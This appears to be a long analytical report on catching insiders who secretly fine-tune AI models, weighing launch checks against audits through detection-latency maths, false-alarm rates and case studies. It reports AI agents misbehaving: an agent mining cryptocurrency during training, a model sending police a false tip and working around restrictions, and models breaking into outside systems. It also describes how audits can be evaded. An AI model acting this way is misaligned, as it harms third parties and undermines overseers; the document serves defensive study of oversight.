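People have misused research computers for private gain, most visibly to mine cryptocurrency. The inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported in 2014 that a researcher had mined bitcoin on supercomputers the foundation supported at two universities. The mining used more than $150,000 worth of computer time and produced bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher claimed to have been running tests, but comparing the use with what the universities had approved was enough to refute this, because neither had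 authorised any tests.

In February 2018, the Russian nuclear weapons centre at Sarov confirmed that some of its engineers had tried to mine cryptocurrency on its computers. According to press reports at the time, they used a supercomputer that was supposed to stay offline, and their attempt to connect it to the internet alerted the security department without anyone having to add up computer time.

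In the third case, an AI agent misused the compute without any person instructing it to. A team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning when the agent began mining cryptocurrency on the training chips. The first sign was a series of firewall alarms about traffic from the training servers, and the team initially suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. It found the real cause by matching the times of the alarms with its logs of the training and of the agent's actions, which amounts to reconciliation. A ledger of hours would not have revealed the mining, because the chips belonged to an approved training job throughout.

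The Sarov and Alibaba cases probably make detection look easier than it would be for an insider altering a model. Miners have to connect to the outside world to get paid, and in both cases that connection raised the alarm. The researcher's job can read a model, train it and save the result without sending any traffic outside the cluster. Until she tries to copy the weights out or use the model, the only evidence against her is in the scheduler's and storage system's records, which someone has to compare with the approvals.

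## How fast detection must be to prevent harm

Someone who compares those records with the approvals will probably find the researcher's job, but by then the altered model may have done its damage. An audit prevents the harm only if

W + A + R < D + G

Both sides count from the start of the run. The left side is the time the company needs. W is the wait until the next audit, A is the time the auditors take to analyse the records, and R is the time it then takes to respond, for instance by stopping the job or deleting the weights. W and A together make up the detection latency. The right side is the time the insider needs. D is the duration of the run, and G is the gap between finished weights and the point of no return.

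G is the hardest of these to estimate because it depends on what the insider intends to do with the model. It can be negative if a copy saved partway through training is good enough for that purpose.

### An audit every two weeks

Suppose a company audits its compute every two weeks, the interval Dean and Larsen propose for public reporting, and then needs five days for analysis and one for the response. A run can start at any point between audits, so the next audit comes 7 days later on average and 14 days later at most. The company therefore acts 13 days after the run starts on average, and 20 days at worst.

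Auditing compute every two weeks is fast enough to stop a large pre-training run. DeepSeek trained V3 in a little under two months, and a company auditing on that schedule would stop a 60-day run with at least 40 days left.

Fine-tuning is usually much quicker. DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours on the last stages of V3's training, which would have taken under two and a half hours on the same 2,048 chips. Muennighoff and colleagues reported in *s1* (2025) that they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples in 26 minutes, using 16 H100s.

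The two-weekly audit is too slow to stop an 8-hour fine-tuning run. Even with the luckiest timing, the company acts six days after the run starts, more than five and a half days after the model is finished. The audit can still prevent the harm if G, the time the insider needs to put the finished model to use, is long enough. The company always acts in time if G is more than about 20 days, and never does if G is less than about five and a half days.

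Between those limits, the result depends on when the run starts. The researcher's 40-hour job takes one and two-thirds days. If she needs another week to reach the point of no return, the company has eight and two-thirds days, and analysis and response take six of them. An audit would therefore have to fall within the first two and two-thirds days. The chance of that is about 19% if she picks her weekend without regard to the audits.

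She might well know the schedule, though, so the company should plan for the worst case. It could instead audit at random times, on average once every two weeks. The chance of an audit within s days is then 1 − e^(−s/14), which is about 17% here whichever day she starts. Compared with a fixed schedule, random timing is slightly less likely to catch an insider who ignores the schedule in time, but much more likely to catch one who plans around it.

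Daily audits would cut the worst case from 20 days to seven, but no schedule could get it below six, because analysis takes five days and the response takes one. A one-day response (R) also depends on someone being willing to act. If the run is the chief executive's, the response may take far longer or never come.

### Checking every hour

A program can do the simplest part of reconciliation without waiting for an auditor. Every hour it could list the running jobs, look for an approval that covers each one, and stop any job that has none. If the comparison and the stop take five minutes, the company acts at most 65 minutes after the start:

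| Run | Audit every two weeks, worst case | Automatic check every hour, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 60 days | Stops it with 40 days to go | Stops it in the second hour |
| The researcher's job, 40 hours | Acts 18 days after it ends | Stops it with nearly 39 hours to go |
| Fine-tuning, 8 hours | Acts almost 20 days after it ends | Stops it with nearly 7 hours to go |
| Fine-tuning, 26 minutes | Acts 20 days after it ends | Acts 39 minutes after it ends |

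The hourly check catches the 8-hour run well before it ends, but it can miss the 26-minute run if it looks only at jobs running at that moment. It should therefore also cover jobs that have ended since the last check. It is too late to stop those runs, but the developer can still lock the weights within an hour of the run ending, which prevents harm unless the insider has already copied or used them.

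As the delay approaches zero, the left side of the condition becomes smaller than the right for almost any run, and auditing prevents the same harm as blocking. The hourly check is still a detective control, but the insider never gets a usable model from the job.

A faster audit has less evidence to examine. An hour into the run, the program lacks most of what a later auditor could use and has little more to go on than a launch check. It would stop the researcher's job if she had no approval but, like a launch check, would probably let the run continue if she had charged it to a colleague's project. A fast audit therefore has most of the weaknesses of blocking as well as its strengths.

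Stopping a job can also be more disruptive than refusing it. If the program mistakenly kills a legitimate run on 1,000 chips after an hour, the run may lose 1,000 GPU-hours of work, whereas a refusal would only have delayed it. Pausing the job, with its weights saved and locked, would avoid most of that loss while a person reviews it.

Developers already use monitors that interrupt running work, although not for this purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors AI agents during tests for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the agent's task and alerts a human. This prevents the flagged action, but the task is already running, so ending it counts as detection with a very short delay. The same design would suit a training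 cluster if the monitored action were copying weights or handing them to another job.

### Who bears the delay

Blocking also causes delay. Suppose a proper review of a project's code and data takes five days, whether it happens before or after the job runs. Reviewing first denies an insider a five-day head start, but it makes everyone else wait five days too. At 200 requests a week, each week's requests would add up to 1,000 job-days of waiting, nearly all of it by honest researchers.

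The case for blocking is therefore strongest when the review is quick or the harm would soon follow launch. A check that a program can finish in milliseconds barely delays honest users, so there is little reason to leave it until after launch. A five-day review of every small experiment would be hard to justify unless a forbidden experiment was likely to do permanent damage.

### Actions that can be undone

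Security researchers have asked the same question about access to files. Dean Povey's *Optimistic Security* (1999) proposed letting people exceed their normal permissions, as long as the system securely records what they do and can roll it back. Allowing first and checking later therefore suits reversible actions. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, described a working version for Unix and complained that security designers rarely consider the risks of refusing access. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, also criticized overly strict systems, likening them to "a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs".

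Training a model passes Povey's test surprisingly well, because a fine-tuning run normally leaves the original weights alone and writes a new set. To undo the run, the company has to delete a few files, including all copies and backups, and check in the storage log that no other job has read them. It would also have to withdraw the researcher's access, because she still has her training examples and could try again. If the company does all this before anyone uses the model, the only permanent loss is 2,560 GPU-hours.

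Copied weights are much harder to deal with. If the copy is on another company machine, investigators may find it through the storage log. If it has left the company, the company cannot delete it, and even an insider who confesses and hands over a disk cannot prove that no other copy exists. Povey's condition fails as soon as the weights are copied, so a control that acts later can only limit the damage.

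The company can slow copying by limiting outgoing traffic from its weight storage. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so at 10 megabytes a second, copying the whole file takes about 28 hours. This adds more than a day to G, which is plenty of time for an hourly check but makes almost no difference to an audit done every two weeks.

The worst case is an altered model that has already helped to build its successor. It may have written training examples for the new model, graded the new model's answers during reinforcement learning, or written some of the training code. Any of these could pass on a secret loyalty, which would remain in the successor even if the company deleted the altered model. The company could undo this by discarding the successor and starting again from the last point it trusts. If the altered model contributed to pre-training,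 the company might have to repeat the whole pre-training run.

A company under competitive pressure would be reluctant to do that on suspicion alone. It would also need to know where the altered model's output had gone. The links between jobs in Dean and Larsen's ledger would help the company trace that output. Without them, it might have to distrust everything it had trained since that weekend.

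This stage may also come sooner than it used to. Now that Claude leads a good part of Anthropic's AI research, a model can probably start to influence its successor within days of going into internal use. Audits every two weeks might once have left time to spare, but they could now come too late.

### Delays in practice

The best-documented failure to act in time comes from the stock market. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30, old code on that server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through, and it turned 212 customer orders into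 4 million trades.

Senior staff noticed almost immediately, as the market opened, that a large volume of positions was building up in one account. But the monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened and could not stop new ones. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the buildup came from, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them. With W close to zero, Knight's losses of about $10 million a minute were due to A and R.

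Knight had also missed an earlier warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. A company that logs every training job but doesn't read the logs would miss warnings in a similar way.

US rules already required brokers to block such orders. A rule that the SEC adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have controls that stop orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset financial limits or are plainly erroneous. Surveillance staff must also get immediate reports of completed trades, so the rule calls for both kinds of control. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff explain the emphasis on prevention by noting that errors in automated trading can compound rapidly. The rule had applied to Knight for more than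 a year by August 2012, and the SEC found that the company lacked adequate controls at the last point before its orders went out.

Blocking suits trading unusually well because a broker cannot simply take back a completed trade, and a program can instantly check an order against a dollar limit. A cap on GPU-hours is about as easy to check, but a rule against secret loyalties is harder to check.

At AI developers, known detection delays have run to weeks or months. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, accused a doctoral intern of tampering with code to disrupt a model-training project. The intern was allegedly unhappy with how the company allocated resources, so this was sabotage and not a bid for power. The tampering took place in June and July 2024, according to an internal memo reported by Wang and Jin for the Shanghai news site Shine. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued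 for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), according to TechNode (2024).

By those dates, the company dismissed the intern between one and three months after the first tampering, though it may have identified the intern earlier. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* cites a Chinese press report that engineers had struggled to find the source of the problem. They knew something was wrong because sabotage disrupts other people's work. A secretly loyal model, however, might perform every task well and give nobody a reason to investigate. A launch check that accepted only reviewed code might have stopped the intern's altered code if it had covered research projects.

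The next case involves an AI agent's action, not a training run, but its dates are unusually clear. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this as one of several cases in which Claude submitted forms or worked around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic apparently discovered the tip in late September, about ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

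The submission could not be undone once the model had sent the form, so even a review the next morning would have been too late. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website's automatic filter had marked the tip as spam and that the site never forwarded it to the police, so it did little damage.

The instructions had the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in lists of exclusions. They told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, among other things, but in Anthropic's words they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic has since blocked live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

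An audit done on time can also miss what it is meant to find. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet, and found three in which it had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

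Roughly seven months had passed since the January break-in, though the record of it had existed all along. Each time an audit misses a run, W grows by at least one audit cycle. If an audit held every two weeks had a 50% chance of catching a given run, and every later audit rechecked the old records with the same chance of catching it, the company would act after 27 days on average instead of 13.

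## False positives, missed runs and where to set the threshold

An audit that flags anything slightly unusual will miss fewer forbidden runs, but someone will then have to investigate many more legitimate jobs. A stricter launch check likewise blocks more legitimate jobs. How strict to make either control depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how rare forbidden runs are.

### Who pays for each mistake

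When a launch check blocks a harmless job because nobody approved it, the researcher has to wait. More accurate software would not help, since the check has applied its rule correctly. The number of these blocks depends on how often researchers want to run unplanned jobs.

When an audit flags a legitimate job, the auditors do most of the extra work. The job has already run, so its owner only has to answer a few questions, but the auditors have to read the records and judge the answers. Each false alarm also makes it easier for them to dismiss the next alarm.

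When either control lets a forbidden training run through, probably nobody at the company notices. If the model later helps someone seize power, most of the people harmed will never have worked there. The company is therefore disrupted by every false positive but suffers little of the harm from a missed run, which gives it a reason to set both controls too loosely.

### One real alarm in 20,000

Suppose a developer runs 5,000 jobs a day and one job a year is malicious. Its audit flags a malicious job with probability t = 90% and wrongly flags a share f = 1% of the honest ones. If p is the share of all jobs that are malicious, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

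pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The company runs 1,825,000 jobs a year, so p is 1 in 1,825,000. The audit raises about 18,250 false alarms a year and an average of 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 20,000 is real.

A more sensitive audit would hardly change this. Even if it caught every malicious job, only one alarm in about 18,000 would be real. The false-positive rate matters far more, and would have to fall to about 1 in 225,000 before one alarm in ten was real. The telemetry classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested had a false-positive rate of about 3%, which would triple the number of false alarms. The assumption of one malicious job a year is also a guess. If the true figure is one a decade, only one alarm in 200,000 is real.

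The company could still afford to investigate every alarm. If each alarm takes half an hour to check and a reviewer costs $100 an hour, checking 50 a day costs about $900,000 a year. That is roughly $1 million for each malicious job caught, which is cheap if the job was part of an attempt to take over a state.

Keeping the reviewers alert is the harder problem. The work would occupy about five people, and each would see a real alarm once every five or six years, after closing some 20,000 false ones.

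A second check on every alarm would reduce false alarms to about 180 a year if it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently. About one in 225 of the remaining alarms would be real, but the chance of catching the malicious job would fall from 90% to 81%. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two programs that read the same scheduler record will both accept a false entry in it.

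The company could instead audit only its 20 largest jobs each day. At the same 1% rate, that gives about 73 false alarms a year, few enough for a reviewer to spend days on each. If the malicious job is among the largest, about one alarm in 80 is real. But the audit would never cover a fine-tuning job on a single server, and on a cluster of 100,000 chips it would probably not cover the researcher's 64-chip job either.

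### What runs on a large cluster

The figure of 5,000 jobs a day is realistic. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. Users submitted an average of 7,200 jobs a day to the larger cluster and 4,400 to the smaller. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi et al., 2025) counted more than 28,000 training jobs in a week on one ByteDance cluster, or about 4,000 a day.

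Most jobs are small, and a few large ones use most of the compute. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports an extreme case in Kalos, a cluster that Shanghai AI Laboratory used to develop language models in 2023. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports the same pattern on an 800-GPU cluster in Japan, where a single project was adapting language models for medical use.

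| Cluster | Small jobs | Large jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's two research clusters | Jobs smaller than one server: over 90% of jobs, under 10% of GPU time | Jobs on 256 or more GPUs: over 66% of GPU time on one cluster, over 52% on the other |
| Kalos | Evaluation: 92.9% of jobs, 0.8% of GPU time | Pre-training: 3.2% of jobs, 94.0% of GPU time |
| SAKURAONE | Jobs on one server: 76.9% of jobs, 1.8% of GPU time | Jobs on 17 or more servers: 3.3% of jobs, 73.3% of GPU time |

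None of these is a leading developer's cluster in late 2026, and the mix of work has changed since. But the pattern held across three organisations that used their chips quite differently, so it probably holds at the largest developers too.

With a size threshold, an auditor on SAKURAONE could have examined one job in thirty and covered nearly three quarters of the GPU time. Such a threshold would work well against an insider secretly building a large model from scratch.

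Evaluation jobs, which test a model, typically arrive in batches, so one project filed under the wrong approval may set off hundreds of alarms. A reviewer can close these alarms together, instead of reviewing each one separately, after checking that the jobs are alike.

### Why size is a weak proxy

Regulators have used thresholds on training compute as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". The thresholds are based on scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But an insider who alters an existing model already has its capabilities and needs compute only to change its behaviour.

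That change can take very little compute, as the last stages of DeepSeek V3's training showed. Konishi and colleagues ran a standard benchmark that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model by training a small set of added weights. It finished in 28 minutes on one server with eight GPUs, or under 4 GPU-hours. Three quarters of the jobs on their cluster also used a single server, so the number of servers would not have set this one apart. The benchmark teaches an ordinary task, and a secret loyalty that survives testing might need much more training, but any practical size limit would allow far more than 4 GPU-hours.

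Limits written for regulators are much too high for this purpose. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model as a new model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. At the fastest training speed that Konishi and colleagues measured, the researcher's job would take about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations, one four-thousandth of that limit. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note that modest further work on a very capable model can substantially change what it can do, but they leave it to regulators to decide how to handle such cases.

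A high limit also no longer catches only pre-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose pre-training ran on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. Its main reinforcement learning campaign then used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, more than twice as many GPU-hours. A size threshold at such a company would flag plenty of routine work on existing models and still miss the small fine-tuning runs.

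### Divided runs

A size threshold also gives an insider a reason to divide a large run into smaller jobs. Banks face the same problem with customers who split payments to stay below a reporting limit, which is called structuring.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines whether cloud companies could detect customers who do this with training runs. In the paper's method, the cloud company first marks every job that could be training, based on its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. It then adds up the jobs that might belong together and flags the customer for inspection if the total is too large. Customers would have to prove their identity, and cloud companies would have to share reports of large jobs with one another or with a regulator.

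They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They base this on assumptions about what cloud companies can record, and they ran no experiment. They also admit that the method could fail if training techniques change so that the parts of a run no longer look connected.

An AI developer is better placed than a cloud company in one respect, because it can see its own researchers' code, data and stored weights. Its storage log can show that one job continued from weights that another had saved. Two features of the proposal carry over less well:

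- Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs, on the grounds that very few companies can afford to train a leading model, so inspections would be rare. A developer with 5,000 jobs a day cannot count on that.
- They suggest ignoring jobs below about 10²⁴ operations, which is more than 100 times the size of the researcher's job. Their aim is to make secret training of a leading model so slow that it is out of date when it finishes. An insider who needs only a small fine-tuning run would not be slowed down at all.

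Legitimate runs are also split into multiple jobs. Meta's clusters limited every job to seven days, so a longer run had to continue as a series of jobs. Li and colleagues report that one ByteDance run on 4,864 GPUs restarted 26 times in 21 hours, with ten of the restarts for debugging. An audit that treated every series of related jobs as suspicious would therefore flag many of a company's most important projects.

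Casper and colleagues propose counting all the compute a project uses, including abandoned attempts, and this suits internal audits well. A series of jobs within one approved project then needs no explanation until its total exceeds the approved amount. The company should also keep a running total for each person, since someone may spread work over several projects.

### Choosing jobs by what they can reach

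A better threshold for small runs would depend on which model a job can alter. The company could examine every job that reads the weights of one of its strongest models and can save a new version of them. That would leave out most evaluation jobs, which have no need to save weights. In Kalos, everything other than evaluation made up only 7% of jobs, so suppose that 4% of the developer's 5,000 daily jobs meet the description:

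| Jobs the audit examines | Jobs a year | False alarms a year | Real alarms, if the malicious job is in scope | Covers a small fine-tuning run of a top model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,825,000 | 18,250 | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| The 20 largest each day | 7,300 | 73 | 1 in 80 | No |
| Those that can alter a top model | 73,000 | 730 | 1 in 800 | Yes |

Two false alarms a day is manageable, and the audit still has a 90% chance of flagging the researcher's job. The company could also keep the size threshold to catch anyone training a large model from scratch. This would add at most 73 false alarms a year.

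Ordinary scheduler records are not enough to apply this rule. *OmniPilot* (2026) used records of 500,000 jobs on a shared cluster, which showed how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model it ran. A developer would have to get the model's name from its storage log or require users to give it at launch. It would also have to keep last year's models on the list for as long as they are nearly as capable as the newest.

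### The alerts about Jérôme Kerviel

All these figures hold only if a reviewer who looks into a real alarm recognises it as real. At the French bank Société Générale, staff looked into dozens of real alarms about one trader and closed them all.

Jérôme Kerviel's job was to exploit small price differences between similar investments, buying one and selling the other so that the bank ran little risk. From 2005 he also made unauthorised one-way bets on the market, small at first and very large from 2007, and hid them behind fictitious trades in the opposite direction. When the bank found out in January 2008, the bets stood at €49 billion. The total loss was €4.9 billion.

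Accounts differ on how many warnings there were. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a news article on the bank's inquiry, reports 93 alerts. InfoQ's *Architecture of a $7 Billion Loss* (2008) cites a French columnist's figure of 75 checks.

The inquiry's interim findings, published with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), show that staff who handled the alerts had rarely broken the bank's procedures. They closed the alerts without finding the fraud for three main reasons:

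- Kerviel gave false explanations, backed in seven cases by forged emails, and staff did not check them.
- He quickly cancelled or changed the trade in question, which made the discrepancy disappear. The bank had no control that examined cancelled trades.
- The procedures did not tell staff to dig deeper or inform a superior, even when the sums were very large, so they generally did neither.

Warnings from outside the trading floor were also ineffective. In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex asked the bank about Kerviel's trading. His manager and a head-office department accepted his answers without checking them, although the answers contradicted what Eurex had said. That month a brokerage subsidiary began investigating the rapid growth of a desk he used. Its investigators suggested contacting the parent bank, but the subsidiary's management thought it was too early.

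The final report, Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), adds that a trading assistant who was supposed to provide the first level of control over Kerviel may have been helping him. The assistant, who belonged to a separate department, had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. When colleagues asked him about a discrepancy in July 2007, he asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on unchanged. The inquiry could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and left the courts to decide whether he was complicit.

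Kerviel's managers also missed a good deal. He had no direct manager for two and a half months in early 2007, when he began taking his largest positions. The new manager had no trading experience and did not examine his traders' profits or positions in detail. An accounting check on the capital the bank had to hold against its exposure to trading partners finally exposed the fraud.

The reviews were far from independent, because most relied on Kerviel's own account. If each of 93 reviews had had an independent 5% chance of exposing him, the chance of all of them failing would have been less than 1%. Kerviel also varied his fictitious trades to avoid dealing repeatedly with the same staff, and few people saw more than a small part of the pattern. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, another news article, says controls were fragmented between business units. Christian Noyer, then governor of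 the Bank of France, told a Senate committee that the controls that did work "were not subject to the appropriate follow-up", according to Accountancy Age's *Bank of France governor slams SocGen's controls*.

Frauds caught at the first alert seldom become famous, so this case cannot show how often follow-up fails. It does show that the people who investigate alarms are part of a detective control. If an AI developer's audit flags the researcher's weekend job, she may well say it was a failed test. Before closing the case, the reviewer should read her training examples, find out where the weights went and look up earlier alerts about her.

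Cancelled jobs need the same scrutiny as completed ones, since a job may have saved usable weights before it stopped. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of GPU time, mostly because researchers routinely stop a run once it has learned enough or is not making progress.

The 90% detection rate in the earlier calculation therefore has to be the share of malicious jobs that the software flags and reviewers then confirm as malicious. If the software flags 90% of malicious jobs but reviewers believe half of the false explanations for them, the audit catches only 45%.

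## What approval and auditing cost researchers

Honest researchers pay for both controls in waiting, paperwork and abandoned experiments, and also in lost privacy.

Launch-time blocking imposes the first three burdens on every job it covers, even those that look harmless. Auditing causes almost no waiting, and the only paperwork can be naming a project when submitting a job. But it records what everybody does, and the few people whose jobs it flags have to explain themselves to a reviewer who has read their files.

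### Idle chips and abandoned experiments

Suppose a team reserves 1,000 H100 chips and leaves them idle for four hours while it seeks approval. In mid-October 2026, the price of an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The 4,000 lost GPU-hours would be worth $10,960 at the rental index price and $14,120 at the advertised price. One such delay every day would cost about $4 million a year at the lower price.

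Most of this cost is avoidable. The team could get approval before reserving the chips, or the scheduler could lend them to other jobs in the meantime. OpenAI reassigned chips in a similar way in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% in the following week, and that other models took up about 85% of the difference. Experiments that needed Astra still had to wait or move.

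Waiting for approval slows research more when each experiment depends on the last. Ten 20-minute experiments in a row take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If each needs its own four-hour approval, the series takes more than 43 hours, which is over five working days. Many researchers would run two or three and guess the results of the rest. The company would have no record of the experiments they skipped, so it would probably underestimate how much its launch check hinders research. A single approval for the whole series would cut the total to 7 hours and 20 minutes.

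### What surveys of software teams found

Much of the best evidence on how approval affects technical work comes from ordinary software development. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who build and run software about how their organisations release changes. It sorted them into four groups by how quickly and how often changes were released, what share of changes failed and how long recovery took. In the lowest group, a finished change typically took one to six months to reach users, and 46–60% of changes caused a failure that needed fixing. In the top group, a change reached users in less than a day, and at most 15% of changes failed.

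Respondents to DORA's survey were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if a senior manager or an outside board had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data supported the idea that slow approval leads teams to release bigger batches less often, and that bigger batches fail more. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

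The same researchers had reached a similar conclusion from their surveys from 2014 to 2017. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by the software vendor Octopus Deploy, quotes their finding that external approval correlated with slower delivery but not with the rate of failed changes. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 result.

The 2019 survey cannot show that approval caused the poor performance. Respondents answered only once, reported their own organisations' performance, and were recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. An organisation may well set up an approval board because its releases keep failing.

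The finding about batches is still a concern for AI developers, because researchers will ask for fewer and broader approvals if every request takes days. A slow launch check may therefore end up less strict than a quick one.

### Accidents and malice

These surveys count a change as failed if it degrades a service and has to be repaired. A secret loyalty would not degrade the service, so the surveys would count the change that introduced it as a success. A sample of 1,000 people is also probably too small to measure something as rare as an insider's bid for power.

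An approval rule also works differently against malice than against accidents. To prevent an accident, the approver has to spot a mistake that the author missed, which is hard for someone far from the work. Having to show the weekend job to someone else may be enough to stop the researcher, because she might be refused or might decide not to ask.

The surveys do give some reason to be pessimistic about approvers who only read a request. If outside boards rarely catch honest mistakes, they will probably do worse with examples written to look harmless.

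DORA agrees that no individual should control a process from end to end, and suggests review by a teammate, backed by automatic limits on things like extra computing cost. This would add little work for researchers and help guard against a junior researcher acting alone, but it would be much less effective against an executive who is the teammate's boss.

### When the override becomes routine

If a check often refuses legitimate work, people start using the emergency override to get their jobs done. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a hospital whose electronic patient records had an override for staff who needed a record that the normal rules did not let them open. They found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

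The staff may not have been careless, because medical care is unpredictable and a rule written in advance cannot list everyone who will need to see a patient's record. Research is unpredictable too, so overriding a launch check could easily become routine. If a few refusals held up urgent work, the people affected would use the override, and their colleagues would notice that they faced no consequences. "Deadline, approver unavailable" would soon become a standard justification, and an insider launching an unauthorized run could use it too.

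Suppose the launch check covers 200 jobs a day and one override a year is malicious:

| Share of covered jobs that use the override | Overrides a year | Malicious share | Review time a day, at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,460 | 1 in 1,460 | 2 hours |
| 50% | 36,500 | 1 in 36,500 | 50 hours |

In the second case the company gets the drawbacks of both controls, because half the jobs start without approval and the other half still wait for reviewers who are too busy to read any justification closely.

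DORA's guidance recommends making normal approval quick enough for emergencies too. An AI developer might do this by having approvers in several time zones. The developer could also track how often each team uses the override, and treat a rise as a sign of a problem with the approval rule.

### What auditors see

Auditing saves researchers from waiting for approval but intrudes more on their privacy. A ledger detailed enough to catch a small fine-tuning run shows who worked on what, when, and with which files. If it includes transcripts of researchers' work with AI agents, it also contains their half-formed ideas, mistakes and possibly complaints about their managers. A launch check needs some of the same information, but only about the jobs it covers.

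How often staff face an investigation depends heavily on which jobs the audit examines. At a developer with 1,000 researchers and 5,000 jobs a day, an audit that examined every job and had a 1% false-positive rate would flag each researcher's legitimate work about 18 times a year on average. If it examined only the jobs that can alter a top model, it would do so about once every 16 months.

Approval and auditing would burden some researchers more than others. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave to test methods for detecting misbehavior. To an auditor, a study that plants a secret loyalty in a model may look just like an insider's real attempt to plant one. These researchers could face constant questions unless their approvals describe the work precisely.

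Frequent questioning may also harm the research. DORA found that a culture of trust, in which people feel safe to take risks and speak up, predicted better software delivery and productivity. This is again a correlation. An audit may well destroy trust if staff experience it as an accusation, but it need not if they know what it collects and who reads it.

The records could even help the kind of insider they are meant to catch. An executive who can search them freely could find out who has been testing a favoured model for hidden loyalties or collecting evidence for a complaint. So the company should log every search and have someone outside the executive's control review the log.

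Deleting records early would protect privacy but could prevent developers from discovering past incidents. Anthropic found a break-in by one of its models about seven months after it happened, and could do so only because the transcripts still existed. A compromise would be to keep records for years if a job involved the strongest models and delete transcripts of routine work after a few months.

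### Jobs that agents launch

AI agents make the burden of approval harder to limit, because they can request jobs all day and night. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. OpenAI published these figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which The Rundown AI summarised in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time measures activity rather than useful work, but the burden of launch checks depends on activity.

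At that rate, a developer with 1,000 researchers would have 5,700 agent workdays every day. If agents launched one job per workday, people would face this much approval work:

| Jobs that need a person's approval | Jobs a day | Full-time approvers, 5 minutes each | Full-time approvers, 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,700 | 59 | 356 |
| 4% of jobs | 228 | 2 or 3 | 14 |

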